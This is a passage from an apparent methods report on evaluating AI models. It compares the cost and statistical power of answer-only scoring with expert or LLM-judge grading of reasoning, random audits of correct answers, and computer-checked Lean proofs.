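| Response and grader | Generating | Reading the reasoning | Budget needed by answer-only scoring |
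|---|---|---|---|
| School problem, cheap LLM judge | $0.015 | $0.0016 | 2.5 times |
| School problem, expensive LLM judge | $0.015 | $0.162 | 0.2 times |
| Olympiad problem, expensive LLM judge | $0.30 | $0.162 | 1.8 times |
| Olympiad problem, expert | $0.30 | $50 | 0.02 times |
| Research problem solved by an agent, referees | $320 | $600 | 0.9 times |

The judges' prices are for olympiad proofs, so they are probably too high for school problems. Expert grading is very poor value when another response costs 30 cents, but about break-even when another response costs $320.

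These figures assume every verdict is right. If a judge reversed a fifth of its verdicts at random, (D/v)² would fall from 0.078 to 0.013, less than half the answer-only value. Such a judge would not be worth using even if it were free.

They also assume that more items are available. IMProofBench has only 77 problems. Once every model has attempted all of them, extra money can pay only for repeated attempts or better grading, which strengthens the case for grading the reasoning.

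A score that varies little from item to item doesn't necessarily need fewer items, because the gap between models may be smaller too. Halving every mark halves both the variation v and the gap D, which leaves D/v unchanged, and some scores shrink the gap more than the variation. In the study by Pathak and colleagues, accuracy on 25 problems typically varied by about 9 points and the reasoning score by less than 4. If two models were 10 points apart on accuracy and 3 points apart on a reasoning score that varied by 4, D/v would be 1.1 for accuracy and 0.75 for reasoning. The reasoning score would then need about 2.2 times as many problems.

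The exam boards had published no marking scheme for six of Lin's questions, mostly essays. The judges repeated their own marks more closely on these than on any other group, but only because they gave every answer nearly the same mark. The answers' average marks had a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 for the other groups, so the marks were almost useless for ranking the writers.

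Testing models on fewer items reduces spending on generation and grading. In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues used results from 213 models to find the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. With 2.5% of MMLU-Pro's items, they predicted scores on the whole benchmark with an average error of 1.2%. The savings could help pay for reading the reasoning. However, an error of that size could easily reverse the order of two leading models that are a point apart, and items that separated older models may be too easy for new ones.

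### A precedent from school exams

Educational testers have long debated whether written answers are worth their cost. In *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (1993), Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer analysed American Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and history and found that the written-answer sections added little information to the multiple-choice sections. Students could choose some of the written questions, and their choices alone were almost as informative as the marks for their answers.

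Written answers are also slow and expensive. Livingston explains in *Constructed-Response Test Questions* that students can answer many more multiple-choice questions in the same time, and that a machine can mark them. So if both kinds of question rank students the same way, multiple choice gives more information for the money.

Livingston nevertheless doubted that multiple-choice questions could replace written ones. Most of the supporting studies had tested a single group of students once. Tall schoolchildren tend to be strong, he pointed out, but three months of physical training would make them stronger without making them taller, so measuring their height would not show the improvement. The relationship between the two scores can also differ between groups. When men and women did equally well on multiple choice, the women typically did better on the written questions.

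The comparison between exams and AI benchmarks fails in several ways. Students who write out an argument have less time for other questions, but many models write out their reasoning anyway, so only the grading adds to the cost. The exams also used different questions for the two formats, whereas a benchmark can score the same response once for the answer and once for the reasoning. Chandak and colleagues' comparison of multiple choice with free answers is a closer parallel, but neither format involves grading the reasoning.

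Livingston's objection is more serious for AI because a developer can train a model directly on whether its final answers are right, while teachers may shift their lessons towards the questions in an exam. Good agreement between answers and reasoning in this year's models is therefore weak evidence that the two will agree in next year's models.

The exam result does support requiring advocates of the more expensive score to show that it adds enough information to justify its price, as Lukhele and colleagues asked of the written sections.

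### Auditing a sample of the correct answers

A benchmark does not have to grade all the reasoning or none of it. An evaluator can score every answer and then have someone grade the reasoning behind m randomly chosen correct ones. With A for accuracy and h for the unsound share of correct answers, as before, the variance of the estimated A(1 − h) over n items is about

(1 − h)² A(1 − A)/n + A² h(1 − h)/m.

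The first term is the uncertainty from the choice of items, and the second is from auditing only some of the correct answers. Suppose a model gets 450 of 1,000 items right and 20% of its correct answers rest on unsound reasoning. The estimated share of items it solves with sound reasoning is 0.45 × 0.80, or 36%. The table gives the standard error of this estimate and the cost of expert grading at $50 per solution.

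| Correct answers audited | Standard error | Expert cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 points | $2,500 |
| 100 | 2.2 points | $5,000 |
| 200 | 1.8 points | $10,000 |
| 450 (all) | 1.5 points | $22,500 |

Auditing 100 answers costs less than a quarter as much as auditing all 450 and increases the standard error by less than half.

The formula doesn't account for grading errors. An evaluator who uses an imperfect LLM judge has to correct for its error rates, which makes the estimate less certain. The formula also gives no credit for wrong answers. An evaluator who wants to award partial credit would need to audit a sample of the wrong answers too, because some of them follow from good reasoning with a mistake at the end.

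If the evaluator can also choose the number of items, the cheapest mix for a given precision is

m/n = √(A h / ((1 − A)(1 − h))) × √(cost per item / cost per audit),

up to the point where every correct answer is audited. In the example, the first square root is 0.45. If an audit costs 25 times as much as generating and matching a response, the evaluator should audit about nine correct answers for every 100 items.

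*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for combining cheap automatic scores with expensive labels. In its experiment, labelling 5% of the responses gave 94% ranking accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The optimal share under the rule was about 17%, so even a much smaller sample was useful.

### Choosing what to audit

The sample must be random, or the evaluator must know how likely each answer was to be chosen. Reading only the suspicious solutions would exaggerate the share of unsound ones. The evaluator can, however, sort the answers into groups, sample randomly within each group and weight the results by group size.

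*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by grouping answers according to the models' own confidence in them. The models were often overconfident, but this does not bias the estimate, because confidence is used only to form the groups. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when labels were divided in proportion to group size. A plain random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping saves some labels with proportional division but wastes many with equal division. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also recommends proportional sampling as a starting point, and advises first subtracting the price of any automatic scores from the budget.

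An LLM judge can reduce the number of expert labels, but less often than one might expect, because experts have to label solutions to measure the judge's errors. Let r be the judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate. In the notation used here, the formula of Choi and colleagues for the labels needed by a direct audit, divided by those needed to calibrate the judge, is

h(1 − h)(r − f)² / [h√(r(1 − r)) + (1 − h)√(f(1 − f))]².

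A value above 1 means the judge saves labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's multiple-choice answers, and only six of the 56 pairings exceeded 1 on MMLU-Pro. None did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its value was only 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as a direct audit.

Ren and colleagues' shortcut panel does even worse. Its recall is 61.2% and its false-alarm rate is 16.8%, so at a true shortcut rate of 20% the formula gives 0.20. An evaluator who wanted only the shortcut rate would need about five times as many expert labels to calibrate the panel as to audit the solutions directly. Reusing one calibration for many models would reduce the number of labels needed per model, but Fiedler showed that reuse can reverse a comparison when the judge's error rates differ between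 models.

A judge can still help choose which items experts mark. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a cheap rater on every item and sends selected items to an expensive one. The savings depend on how much the true marks vary, how accurate the cheap rater is and whether its errors are concentrated on particular items. If its errors are spread evenly, there is little to gain from choosing which items to send.

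### Checkable questions and computer-checked proofs

Benchmark makers can also design problems so that a program can check more of the work. IMProofBench attaches 129 subquestions with definite answers to its 77 proof problems. Schmitt and colleagues use these subquestions to test many models whose proofs no expert has graded. A model can use up to 100,000 tokens on each subquestion, which would cost $1.50 at GPT-5.4's output price, far less than a mathematician's time.

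The subquestions have a correlation of 0.51 with the expert grades, so they are suitable for a first sorting of models. An author could make them more informative by trying to answer each one by brute force and replacing any that can be answered without the main result.

Computer-checked proofs offer much stronger evidence. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Scoring is pass or fail and takes as little work as answer matching, but a pass certifies the whole argument. An unsound proof of the stated theorem can pass only if the checker has a fault or the model uses a command that makes Lean accept a claim without proof.

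The difficult part is stating the theorem correctly. A small mistake in the formal version can make it easier to prove than the original, or even trivial, and the checker would still accept the proof. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of research in theoretical computer science, experts with PhD-level training compare each formal statement with the theorem in the source paper. They also confirm that the reference proof runs without commands that bypass checking, and a second expert then reviews it. Experts therefore check each item instead of each response, so the expert work per model falls as more models take the test.

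Formal proofs suit mathematics and parts of computer science much better than tasks such as identifying a chemical or making an engineering judgement. The score also depends on how well a model writes Lean, so a model could understand an argument and still fail to formalize it. Grayzel expects people and LLMs to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover much more of research mathematics.

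### Choosing by purpose

Answer-only scoring is usually enough for tracking one model through successive versions, provided that the items, prompts and extraction rule stay the same. The evaluator should also audit the reasoning behind about 100 correct answers at the start and again after any major change in training. These audits would detect large changes in the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning. A rise from 20% to 35%, about the size of the increase in shortcuts between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would be 2.4 standard errors with 100 audits each time. A rise of 5 points would probably go unnoticed.

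Answers alone can also rank models whose accuracies are far apart. Among the eleven models Ren and colleagues studied, an accuracy ratio above 1.64 was enough to determine which of two models ranked higher. On a new benchmark, a small audit of the models with the most and least convincing reasoning would roughly estimate the ratio to use. If two models' accuracy ratio is below that threshold, the evaluator should treat them as close competitors.

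Close leaders need more work:

1. Check for scoring faults and missing answers, which can easily outweigh a gap of a few points.
2. Run a pilot in which both methods score the same 100 or so items, and estimate D and v for each method. Measure the grader's error rates separately for each model.
3. Compare (D/v)²/(g + s). With 100 items, chance alone moves the gap by about one standard error, so the pilot can rule out a very poor method but cannot choose between two similar ones. If the results are similar, use answer-only scoring with more items or several versions of each item.
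4. Fix the method before the main run and use new items for it. Otherwise the evaluator may pick the score that happened to favour one model in the pilot.
5. If the main run does not separate the models, report a tie.

Two models can tie on answers but differ in how well they reason, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did. Someone who cares which model argues better should grade the reasoning, even if answer-only scoring separates models at lower cost, because the two scores measure different things.

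An answer-only score is not enough to support a claim about reasoning itself. Computer-checked proofs are the best choice when a problem has a reliable formal statement. For other problems, the evaluator should define unsound reasoning in advance, have experts audit a random sample of each model's correct answers, and publish the share with unsound reasoning along with a confidence interval. If that share is about 20%, auditing 100 correct answers gives a standard error of 4 percentage points, and halving the error takes 400 audits. A hundred audits are plenty to show that a model often reaches right answers by unsound reasoning, but too few to show a small difference between two models.
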